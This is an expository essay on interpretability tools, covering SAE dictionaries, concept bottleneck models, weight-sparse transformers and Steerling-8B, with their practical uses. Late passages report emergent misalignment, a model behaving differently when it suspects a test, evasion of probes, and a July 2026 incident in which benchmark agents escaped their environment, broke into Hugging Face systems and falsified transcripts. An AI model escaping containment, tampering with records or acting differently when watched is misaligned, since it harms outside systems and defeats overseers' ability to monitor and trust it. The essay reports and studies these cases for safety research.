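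To address this, the team trains each later SAE only on what is new at its layer. They fit a linear map that predicts a later activation from an earlier one, subtract the prediction and train the SAE on the difference. When they replaced four to seven layers of Gemma 2 9B in a single run, the loss rose by 0.74 to 1.09, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. But even an increase of 0.74 roughly halves the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token.

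The new SAEs did worse than ordinary SAEs at removing misleading cues. On an automated test similar to SHIFT, where zero means no improvement, ordinary SAEs for Pythia-1.4B had average scores between −0.043 and 0.045. The new ones scored between −0.124 and 0.032, with the worst result when latents were removed at all four layers together. Poduval and colleagues conclude that such edits can also remove information the task needs. The low scores for both kinds of SAE suggest that SHIFT may depend heavily on a person choosing the latents carefully, although the models and tasks differ.

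### Changing the weights

Latents can also guide training, so that the result stays in the weights. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, block the directions of unwanted concepts while they fine-tune a model. If the blocked directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$ are at right angles to one another, each activation becomes

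$$x' = x - \sum_i (d_i \cdot x)\,d_i.$$

The model can't reduce its training loss by using the blocked concepts, so training favours solutions that don't need them. Afterwards, the researchers remove the block and keep the new weights.

The method was tested on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Blocking the chosen directions during fine-tuning made misaligned answers about ten times rarer, without changing the training data or harming performance on the training task. The change lasts longer than steering, but it controls what a model learns next rather than removing what it already knows. The method also requires finding the right directions first.

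Researchers can instead use latents to choose the training data. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Minegishi and co-workers, who fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on a mixture of secure and insecure examples. Removing the half of the data closest to toxic latents reduced the number of misaligned outputs from 87 to 57. This worked better than removing data at random, but using a language model to judge the examples directly worked about as well.

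*PEAK* (2026) uses latents to remove a concept from the weights of an image model. The method trains a dictionary on the original model, freezes it and finds the latents for the unwanted concept. It then adjusts the model's weights to suppress those latents while keeping the responses of the others close to the original. Because the change is in the weights, it doesn't have to be reapplied for each image, and a user can't simply switch it off.

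But a dictionary doesn't capture everything, so a model could in principle satisfy this training target and still keep the concept somewhere the dictionary misses. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) describes a way to audit erasure methods, using SAEs trained on the original model to compare latents before and after erasure. The audit then tests whether directions from the original model restore the concept more effectively than matched control directions.

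### Adjusting a behaviour or reorganising the computation

Steering, clamping and removing latents all adjust a model's behaviour by changing its activations, which the network then processes with the same weights. Reorganising the computation would mean changing the steps that lead to an answer. For example, the small transformer that adds numbers with Fourier transforms could be made to use carries instead, or an EEG model could be made to detect disease without relying on age.

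SHIFT with retraining is a step in this direction because the classifier ends up using different information. But the underlying language model keeps the same weights and still computes gender without the edit. Concept ablation fine-tuning does change the language model's weights, but we can't tell from a drop in harmful answers how the model computes the new ones.

To show that they had reorganised a model, researchers would need to describe the intended steps in advance, change the weights and then test the model without further edits. Its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs should match those steps, and so should its errors. For example, if a model adds with carries, then with the carry disabled it should still get 12 + 34 right but answer 32 for 17 + 25. A circuit diagram of the new steps would help if error nodes contributed little to the result.

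Concepts that the researchers claim to have separated should also change independently. In the EEG case, it would have to be possible to edit disease without changing age, and age without changing disease, across a range of edit strengths and without harming the model's other abilities. The edit would also have to remove the old computation. If a little fine-tuning or a direction from the original model quickly restored the old behaviour, the edit would only have hidden that computation.

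Ordinary fine-tuning towards the same behaviour is an essential comparison, because it can also change how a model computes without anyone identifying a concept.

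## Can a model be trained so that its parts are concepts from the start?

Developers can choose the concepts first and train a model to use them, instead of extracting concepts from a finished model. In narrow tasks with a suitable list of concepts, such models can be about as accurate as ordinary ones. For general language, the models built so far either keep a part that has no named concepts or need far more computing power. The largest has 8 billion parameters and scores below most of the ordinary models its developers compared it with.

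### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. A neural network $\phi$ scores each concept on a list, and a second, usually simple, function $\psi$ predicts the answer from those scores alone:

$$x \xrightarrow{\phi} c \xrightarrow{\psi} y.$$

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the standard form of the approach in 2020. Training usually requires examples that people have labelled with both the answer and the concepts.

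Suppose a model judges from an X-ray whether a knee has severe arthritis. It scores bone spurs ($s$) and joint narrowing ($n$) from 0 to 1, calculates $2s + 3n - 2.5$, and predicts "severe" if the result is positive.

| | Bone spurs | Narrowed joint | Result | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own scores | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 | not severe |
| After a doctor's correction | 0.9 | 1 | 2.3 | severe |

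If the model misses a narrowed joint, a doctor who sees it can change the score for joint narrowing, and the prediction changes with it. Unlike a latent in an ordinary model, the score doesn't need to be interpreted first. But the doctor still can't see why the model made the mistake, because the network that produces the scores is a black box.

### Leakage

The correction works as expected only if each score measures just the concept it is named after. Suppose severity also depends on the patient's age, which isn't on the list but affects how the X-ray looks. If developers train both steps together, the network can lower its error by encoding age in the scores. In younger patients, it might score a normal joint as 0.1 and a narrowed joint as 0.8, while in older patients it might score them as 0.2 and 0.9. Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no, but a flexible second step can recover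 the age group from the exact value. A doctor who corrects a score from 0.1 to 0.9 would then also change the encoded age group from younger to older.

Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it, task leakage, by comparing how much the predicted concept $\hat{C}_i$ and the true concept $C_i$ reveal about the answer $Y$:

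$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. In an extreme version of the example, age alone determines the answer, half of the patients are old, and narrowed joints are equally common in both age groups. The true concept then carries 0 bits of information about the answer, while the score carries 1 bit, even though the model identifies every narrowed joint correctly. Scores can also leak information about other concepts on the list.

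One partial remedy, described in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), is to train the second step on the true concept labels. That step can't learn to use the network's hidden code because it is never trained on it, but it also isn't trained to handle the network's mistakes. Another partial remedy is to round every score to yes or no, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls an ad hoc restriction. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that leakage is weaker with yes-or-no concepts but still happens. For example, a network with a long list of concepts could answer "yes" to an irrelevant one as a signal to the second step.

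A low leakage score can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured task leakage in four designs, with one training run each. The basic concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two more elaborate designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than its concepts.

Some designs add a path that lets information bypass the concepts, because a fixed list rarely covers everything a task requires. Removing this path can make the model much less accurate, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Like an error node in a circuit diagram, the path carries what the concepts don't capture, so part of the model's computation remains unexplained. Because the path is separate, developers can at least measure how much the model depends on it.

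### Concept bottlenecks for text

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues added concept layers to existing language models in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024). To classify text, they asked ChatGPT for 208 to 476 relevant concepts per dataset and labelled the training examples automatically by measuring how similar each text was to each concept. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of that of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa model on all four datasets. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, it was 98.1%, compared with 97.8% for the ordinary model.

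The researchers also removed the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp classifier. This changed its predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive, including one that praised the lobster tails but complained about the price. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews described something as overpriced. It may have misjudged the rest, or the unit may respond to more than the concept it is named for.

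The training procedure gives a reason to suspect the second explanation. To correct the automatic labels, the researchers set a concept's target to zero whenever the concept belonged to a different class from the example. A positive review that complains about prices therefore gets a target of zero for "overpriced", so the unit learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". This correction raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average, but only by putting information about the answer into the concept labels.

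Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated how well the texts that most activated each unit matched its name. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier method. As with latents, strong examples are the easiest to describe, so this check could miss the problem with positive reviews.

Generating text was harder. Sun and colleagues adapted Llama 3 8B, but the concepts were only the datasets' own categories, such as world, sport, business and technology news. Since a handful of categories can't determine the next word, the model also has a layer of unnamed units. Training penalises this layer if a classifier can detect the named concepts in it. Turning up a news category produced the right kind of article 85% of the time with this penalty and 52% without it. The effect on fluency varied. Perplexity, which is lower when another language model can predict the text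 more easily, rose from 6.6 to 13.0 for Yelp reviews but fell slightly for encyclopedia-style text.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Developers can also make a model simpler without choosing its concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

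The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. The circuit needs no error nodes because its nodes are parts of the model.

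A circuit for closing lists passed a stronger test: researchers used their understanding of it to predict the model's mistakes. The model decides whether a list is inside another list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens. With invented numbers, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates nested lists from simple ones. In a nested list of 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, so the model should mistake the list for a simple one. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

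Such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. The team that developed them has struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and thinks they are unlikely ever to match the strongest systems. The interpretations also come from this team, which studied three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Some nodes still had several roles, especially in harder tasks.

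*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work to single weights and finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, far more than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with small networks that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation mark type in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. This may be a better use of sparse models than competing with ordinary ones, but the team tried it on only two tasks.

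### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is the most ambitious attempt to build named concepts into a model. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* how the company built a list of 33,732 concepts from millions of documents and automatically labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with them. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words rather than only to predict the next one.

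The concepts enter just before the output. The model splits its last activation $h$ into three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}.$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The final step is linear, so the score for each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts. A user can see how much "risk and danger" contributed to a word's score, or change that contribution. But as with error nodes, including the remainder makes the sum exact however poor the concepts are. The sum also doesn't explain how the earlier layers compute the concepts.

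*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a version without the remainder, in which every prediction had to go through named or unnamed concepts. In a later test on a model with roughly a billion parameters, leaving out the remainder lowered accuracy from about 36% to 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* calls this loss large and persistent, and the final model keeps the remainder.

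According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), concepts account for more than 84% of the contributions to the model's word scores, and removing the rest from the trained model makes little difference on several benchmarks. The 84% includes the unnamed concepts, which people have to interpret after training, as they do with latents. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports finding unnamed concepts for British spelling and for "you" in six languages.

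The percentage can also overstate how much the concepts explain, because the company adds up the contributions without their signs. If the named concepts contribute 3 to a word's score, the unnamed ones −3 and the remainder 1, the concepts' share is 6/7, or 86%, even though they cancel out and the remainder determines the score. This example is invented and extreme, and such cancellation may be rare in practice.

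### What the concepts cost and who checked them

The developers compared Steerling with six open models on seven benchmarks:

| Model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

These scores don't isolate the concepts' effect on performance, because developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power to train the other models. For a fairer comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without concepts. The models with concepts performed slightly worse, and the gap didn't grow with scale. Even the largest of these models took only about 1/250 of Steerling's computing power to train, so the gap at full size is an extrapolation.

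Guide Labs also did most of the checking. In a study of 100 concepts, nine people saw the words most closely associated with each concept in the labelled text. They recognised a clear concept in 55% of their responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. In a follow-up with 34 concepts, the company's automatic labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by people. These results are good evidence for the list of names, but they don't test whether the trained model uses the concepts in the same sense. For that, a language model rated how well the words each concept promotes fit its name, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

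To limit leakage during training, the developers often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones, so that the final step would learn to use concepts in their intended sense. In a small-scale test, phasing out this replacement completely early in training lowered the fit between concepts and their names from about 3.7 to 2.6. The model remained just as capable, so benchmarks of ability would not have revealed the problem.

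Building concepts into a model didn't make steering clearly better than prompting. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of a concept with the quality of the text, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports a score of 1.02 for steering an earlier version of its model and 1.16 for describing the concept in the prompt. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Further training, which included practice with steering, raised the steering score to 1.15.

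Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, independently tested Steerling on messages from patients, some of whom needed urgent care. Steerling recognised 47 of the 132 urgent cases written by a physician and missed 85. Changing the 20 concepts most closely linked to each kind of emergency corrected 17 of the misses but made 25 of the correct answers wrong. Changing random concepts corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong, and the difference between the targeted and random changes was not statistically significant.

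This is a poor result for concept steering, but the model was also a poor choice for the task. Across all 400 messages, it flagged 35% of the urgent ones and about 30% of the harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart. If it had answered the 132 cases again at random, with the same 36% chance of flagging each one, it would have corrected about 30 misses and made about 30 correct answers wrong. The changes caused by random concepts look much like these chance results. The concept list is also general, with only about 8% of it about medicine, though Basu and colleagues describe the concepts as medical. The test shows that editing these concepts doesn't make a weak model good at the task, but leaves open whether it would help a model that can already do it.

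### Should important decisions use black boxes at all?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions require inherently interpretable models, not explanations of black boxes. A separate explanation can misdescribe the model, whereas people can inspect an interpretable model directly.

Rudin's 2026 case is largely statistical. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she told Scallan (2026) that data on loans, crime and many health problems are too noisy to support very complex models. For example, if a model is right in 70% of 1,000 test cases, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a complex model's lead of a point or two could easily be luck. Rudin and her collaborators have proved that, under general conditions, simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. Many models then fit the data about equally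 well. She calls these models a Rashomon set, and some of them are usually simple.

She also gives a practical reason from her work on maintaining New York's power grid, where a black box recommended repairs that made no sense. After she switched to simple models, the engineers could spot errors in both the models and the data, and the results became more accurate than the black box's.

The usual reply is that this doesn't carry over to language and images, where no interpretable model has matched the strongest systems. That is still true of general-purpose language models. Steerling trails Llama 3 8B by more than 8 points, and the strongest current systems are far ahead of both. A competitive version may still be possible, since nobody has trained a model like Steerling with comparable resources. But text contains a great deal of detail that a larger model can learn, so Rudin's argument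 from noisy data gives little reason to expect a simple model to do as well.

The reply is weaker for narrow text tasks, where Sun and colleagues roughly matched an ordinary classifier. For images, how well a bottleneck works depends on whether its concepts cover what the task requires.

Many high-stakes decisions fall between these cases, because the decision may be simple but the evidence is a scan or a written note. A concept bottleneck suits them fairly well, since a doctor can check each named finding against the scan and follow how the findings lead to the decision. But it meets only part of Rudin's demand, because a black box still produces the findings, and leakage can make the scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after.

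## Where have these methods proved useful in practice?

Dictionaries of latents have few documented uses outside interpretability research, and most of those are trials. When researchers know what they are looking for, simpler methods usually work as well or better. Dictionaries seem more useful when nobody knows what to look for, though the evidence for this is thinner. AI companies use interpretability in safety testing, but often with tools other than dictionaries.

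### What a user needs

A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's reading of a scan needs a reason they can check against the patient. A bank's risk officer needs, for each rejected loan, a reason the applicant could contest, and a way to fix the model if the reason is bad. A safety auditor needs warnings that arrive in time and are usually right.

A dictionary gives each of them a ranked list of latents. In an invented example, the list for a rejected loan begins with "monthly payments", "formal letters" and "the word *since*". The officer can see from the list what was active, but not whether the decision would have been different without it. Some of the labels are probably wrong. The experts who used DECODE judged only about half of one dictionary's latents to be well explained. If the top five latents on a list were typical and independent, the chance that all five had good labels would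 be about 3%. The real reason could also be in the leftover vector, which has no labels.

Researchers can reduce these problems by ablating latents, testing descriptions and measuring the reconstruction error. Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on how well a simpler method would do.

### Probes with and without a dictionary

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made this comparison on 113 datasets. Each dataset asks a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a tweet expresses happiness. An ordinary probe learns the answer from Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token. An SAE probe learns it from a few latents, which the researchers chose by how much their average values differ between the two groups of training texts:

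$$d_i = \lvert \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{yes}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{no}} \rvert.$$

Here $\bar{z}_i^{\,\text{yes}}$ is latent $i$'s average value on texts where the answer is yes, and $\bar{z}_i^{\,\text{no}}$ is its average on texts where the answer is no. The main SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences.

The team expected SAE probes to do better when the training data were poor. If one latent already represents the property, a few examples might be enough to find it, whereas an ordinary probe has to learn a direction made up of 3,584 numbers.

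With many dictionaries and settings to try, some SAE probe will beat the ordinary methods on some dataset by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues compared two toolkits, one with five ordinary methods and the other with the same five plus SAE probes. For each dataset, they picked the method in each toolkit that did best on validation data, then scored only that method on the test data. They couldn't do this for noisy labels or shifted data, where the validation data are misleading, so they compared one SAE probe with logistic regression.

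| Condition | Set-up | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | Slightly lower average score |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| Imbalance | "Yes" in 5% to 95% of examples | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Test texts unlike the training texts | Often worse |

In the standard condition, an SAE probe was the best on validation data for only 14 of the 113 datasets. In the harder conditions, it was the best for as many as 40, but choosing it didn't raise the average test score.

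The shifted data included sentences in a different language and questions about cartoon characters in place of historical figures. To find out why SAE probes did badly on it, the researchers asked a language model to rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. For detecting the phrase "living room", it ranked a latent for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top latent raised the score on the shifted data by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a second task the gain was 0.052, while a third task seemed to need all eight latents. The descriptions therefore helped to improve an SAE probe, though the ordinary probe handled the shifted data better to begin with.

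Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes three of the people behind this study, also published negative results in 2025. The team had expected a classifier built on a few interpretable latents to be more robust on unfamiliar data. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this was mostly false and that dictionaries did similarly poorly at making models unlearn things. AxBench had found that they did poorly at steering too. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite a study by Farrell and co-workers in which fixing latents' values removed bioweapons knowledge less effectively than simpler methods did.

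### Known and unknown targets

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they lose some of what it has. When labelled examples exist, an ordinary probe can fit its direction to the exact property, whereas an SAE probe has to combine latents that were trained to reconstruct activations. The SAE can help only by making the right direction easier to find, and in these tests it rarely helped enough for the SAE probe to outperform the ordinary one.

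Training a probe requires labels, and labelling requires a named property. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives some customers bad advice and nobody knows why. An analyst can run good and bad conversations through a dictionary, rank the latents by the formula above and read the descriptions of those at the top. The analyst has already sorted the conversations, so the descriptions are the result rather than a means of classification.

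Latents that seem to distinguish two groups of conversations are only hypotheses. If the analyst tests 16,384 latents and each has a 1% chance of passing by luck, about 164 will pass even if the groups don't differ. The analyst therefore has to test the most plausible ones on new conversations. A latent that passes this second test is useful even if it isn't one of the model's own units, so the flaws of dictionaries matter less here than in claims about how the model works.

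In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team's experience, Nanda said that dictionaries are "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses but work less well than probes and steering vectors when the concept is known. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Movva and co-workers in which a latent for mentions of surprise or shock predicted that readers would engage with a news story, and a latent for food safety problems predicted low restaurant ratings. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a study by Smith and Brinkmann that used latents to identify misaligned features in a preference model, which scores answers according to what people are likely to prefer.

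Other results count against the claim. Kantamneni and colleagues at first thought that SAEs were good at exposing misleading cues and faulty labels in datasets, problems that nobody names in advance, but they then got similar results with simple methods. In the audit of a deliberately misaligned Claude model, SAEs also failed to reveal the idea behind the biases. A dictionary is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses, but few studies have tested whether it works better than alternatives such as asking a strong language model to compare the two sets of texts.

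### Detecting AI-written text

Schools, journals and employers use detectors of AI-written text, and a wrong answer can harm the person accused. The most accurate detectors are language models fine-tuned for the task, which give no reasons. Dugan and colleagues, from the University of Pennsylvania and Google DeepMind, built detectors from latents instead:

1. They ran each document through Gemma 2 2B and recorded the highest value of every latent at four layers.
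2. A language model described each latent, then used the description to predict how strongly the latent would respond to other documents.
3. They discarded every latent whose predicted and actual levels had a correlation below 0.7.
4. They trained a simple classifier that adds up weighted values of the remaining latents.

The third step addresses the problem with the loan officer's list, because latents with poor descriptions can't affect the decision. The classifier's score is also a sum, so an auditor can see exactly how much each latent contributed.

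The table compares detectors on text from the same collection as the training data and on a separate test set. The first two columns give the chance, in percent, that the detector ranks an AI-written text above a human-written one. The last column gives the share of AI-written texts the detector catches when it wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones.

| Detector | Familiar text | New text | Caught in new text |
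|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B | 99.8 | 85.6 | 53.2% |
| Grammar and style features | 81.9 | 77.7 | 33.6% |
| Latents from the fine-tuned model | 99.2 | 82.4 | 49.1% |
| Latents from the original model, general SAE | 95.2 | 88.2 | 61.3% |
| Latents from the original model, adapted SAE | 96.9 | 95.3 | 89.2% |

The researchers made the adapted SAE by training a public SAE further on text from the detection task. On new text, it caught far more than the fine-tuned detector and more than the best of four ready-made detectors, which caught 75%. Adaptation also made the descriptions more usable. Discarding the poorly described latents cut the general SAE's detection rate from 81.8% to 61.3% but didn't lower the adapted SAE's. This fits the earlier finding that medical SAEs describe medical text better than general ones.

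The result seems to contradict Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that SAE probes did worse on shifted data. But the main comparison here is with a fine-tuned model, which can become too specialised to its training data. That comparison doesn't include a plain probe on the original Gemma's activations, so the advantage may come from not fine-tuning the model rather than from the SAE's dictionary.

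Someone accused by a detector faces two further difficulties. First, the best classifier reads the original model and doesn't explain the decision of an existing fine-tuned detector, while the classifier that reads the fine-tuned detector's latents copies its failures on new text. Second, an error rate of 5% means flagging 50 of every 1,000 honest essays, and knowing the reason for a false accusation helps only if someone will consider an appeal.

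In some settings, latents aren't needed. For example, the detector based on grammar and style caught essentially every peer review written by GPT-4o while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. The researchers have released their code and models, but they report only tests on collections of text, not use by a school or journal.

### Warnings of robot failure

A robot could ask for help if an impending failure were detected early enough. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, looked for early signs of failure in OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. They ran it 500 times in a simulator on ten household tasks, and it succeeded in 51.6% of runs.

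Earlier work measured how far ahead of a run's end an alarm came, but the robot may already be unable to recover when the alarm comes. Rogers and colleagues therefore estimated a point of no return for each failed run. They restored the run to saved moments, let the model continue from each one several times, and found the moment after which it almost never succeeded. An alarm counted as useful only if it came before that point.

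| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures caught in time | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

These rates would be a problem for a more reliable robot. If a robot succeeded in 950 of 1,000 runs and the rates in the middle row still applied, the system would raise about 240 false alarms and give 28 timely warnings, so an operator would soon learn to ignore it.

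The dictionary added little to the prediction. Before the point of no return, the score was 0.71 with latents and 0.65 with raw activations, where 0.5 is chance, and the margins of error overlap heavily. The activations also came from the model's first layer, averaged over the image, so they may mostly describe what the camera sees. If so, the predictions could be based on visible signs of failure rather than on the model detecting the failure.

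The latents add a description of the failure that an engineer could use. Of the 30 runs in which latent 480 was most active, 29 failed, and the robot was typically almost motionless near the object it should have moved. However, a "failure" latent might simply respond to a hard task. OpenVLA put two moka pots on a stove in only 12% of attempts, so a latent that responded only to this task would have about 26 failures in its top 30 runs. This explanation is less likely for latent 480 because its top runs came from four tasks.

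A second model wrote descriptions of what the robot was doing when selected latents became active. On new clips, these descriptions predicted the latents' activity with an average score of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions shuffled between latents. One of the original descriptions, about an open gripper approaching a pot, scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Nobody has yet used the descriptions to improve the robot, and all the evidence comes from simulation.

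### Finding faults in language models

SHIFT remains the clearest case of people using latents to find and remove a bias, though it was also an experiment. Kantamneni and colleagues list only a few other successes on practical tasks. In one, Karvonen and co-workers stopped a model from writing regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text) by ablating latents, which worked better than the alternatives when labelled data were scarce. Each of these studies covers a single example, and some compared their method with stronger alternatives than others did.

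AI companies have also used interpretability on models they were about to release. The best-known case is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose figures Henry (2026) summarises in *Unread, Not Unreadable*. Anthropic tested the model in 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. It never misbehaved, but in more than 80 it said that it suspected a test. The researchers found directions in its activations for this suspicion. Some were simply the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Steering the model away from these directions made it voice suspicion less often, and steering away from some of them also raised the rate of misaligned actions to 8 or 9%. Steering along random directions had neither effect.

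Nanda calls this repairing a broken test. The score of zero had shown how the model behaves when it thinks someone is testing it, and steering gave a better idea of how it behaves otherwise. According to Henry, Anthropic interpreted the result more cautiously. Even at its worst, the steered model was no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%, and the researchers thought that recognising a test mainly reminded the model of its principles. Under either interpretation, the audit produced information that the ordinary test lacked, without needing a dictionary. Natural language autoencoders have since become part of the same audits.

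Investigators don't always have this kind of access. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and did not find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers could no longer query the main model involved.

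Henry, who develops probes himself, concludes that nobody read the model's internal states during the incident, as far as the published reports show. A second source of evidence would have been valuable, because the agents were tampering with the first. But the incident doesn't show that existing tools would have worked. Henry quotes DeepMind's team as saying that most techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning, and the incident involved all three. He also cites Bailey and co-workers, who reduced a probe's detection rate to zero when they had access to the probe or control over the model's training.

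### What it costs

Much of the research on dictionaries uses Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of more than 400 dictionaries for three sizes of Gemma 2. Shi and colleagues report that training the collection took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020. Anyone can now use these dictionaries for free, but a company with its own model has to train its own dictionaries. Two published procedures each use 500 million tokens to train a single dictionary at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. By comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues trained each ordinary probe on at most 1,024 labelled examples.

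Testing how good a dictionary is takes extra computing time. The eight tests in the SAEBench benchmark take about 110 minutes per dictionary on one graphics card, after two and a half hours of setup. Shi and colleagues also describe Chanin's audit of this benchmark, which used 500 to 650 hours on a high-end chip to evaluate the dictionaries and about 84 hours to train them.

The audit found that many of the tests couldn't distinguish similar dictionaries. When three copies of each dictionary differed only in their random starting values, just 7 of 34 versions of the tests showed a difference between designs that was distinguishable from chance. The most reliable test used Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. One of the least reliable was an automated version of the SHIFT experiment. In data with known features, it ranked a dictionary containing a quarter of the true features, with exactly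 the right values, below 11 of 35 trained ones. A company that used this test to choose a dictionary for removing bias could therefore pick the wrong one.

### Two laboratories change course

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, announced in December 2025 that DeepMind's team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tests that researchers can run today and that stand in for a larger goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from noticing that they are being tested, the proxy task could be to stop a current model from noticing it.

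The team's work on dictionaries was one reason for the change. For much of 2024, it tried to improve the balance between reconstruction and sparsity, and it got better numbers. But nobody could say how much reconstruction error was acceptable, or what reducing it would make possible. The team learned far more once it asked whether dictionaries beat other methods at specific jobs. Another reason was that models had become capable enough to show worrying behaviour that researchers could study directly, such as recognising when they were being tested.

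*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. The approach still allows open-ended exploration, but in his talk Nanda suggested stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that would confirm the finding. The team doesn't rule out that full reverse-engineering could work with more time and money, and it doesn't ask others to stop pursuing it. Nanda sounds more pessimistic in an interview with Robert Wiblin, who says in his introduction that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision "probably dead".

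Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), describes the team's old aim as fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

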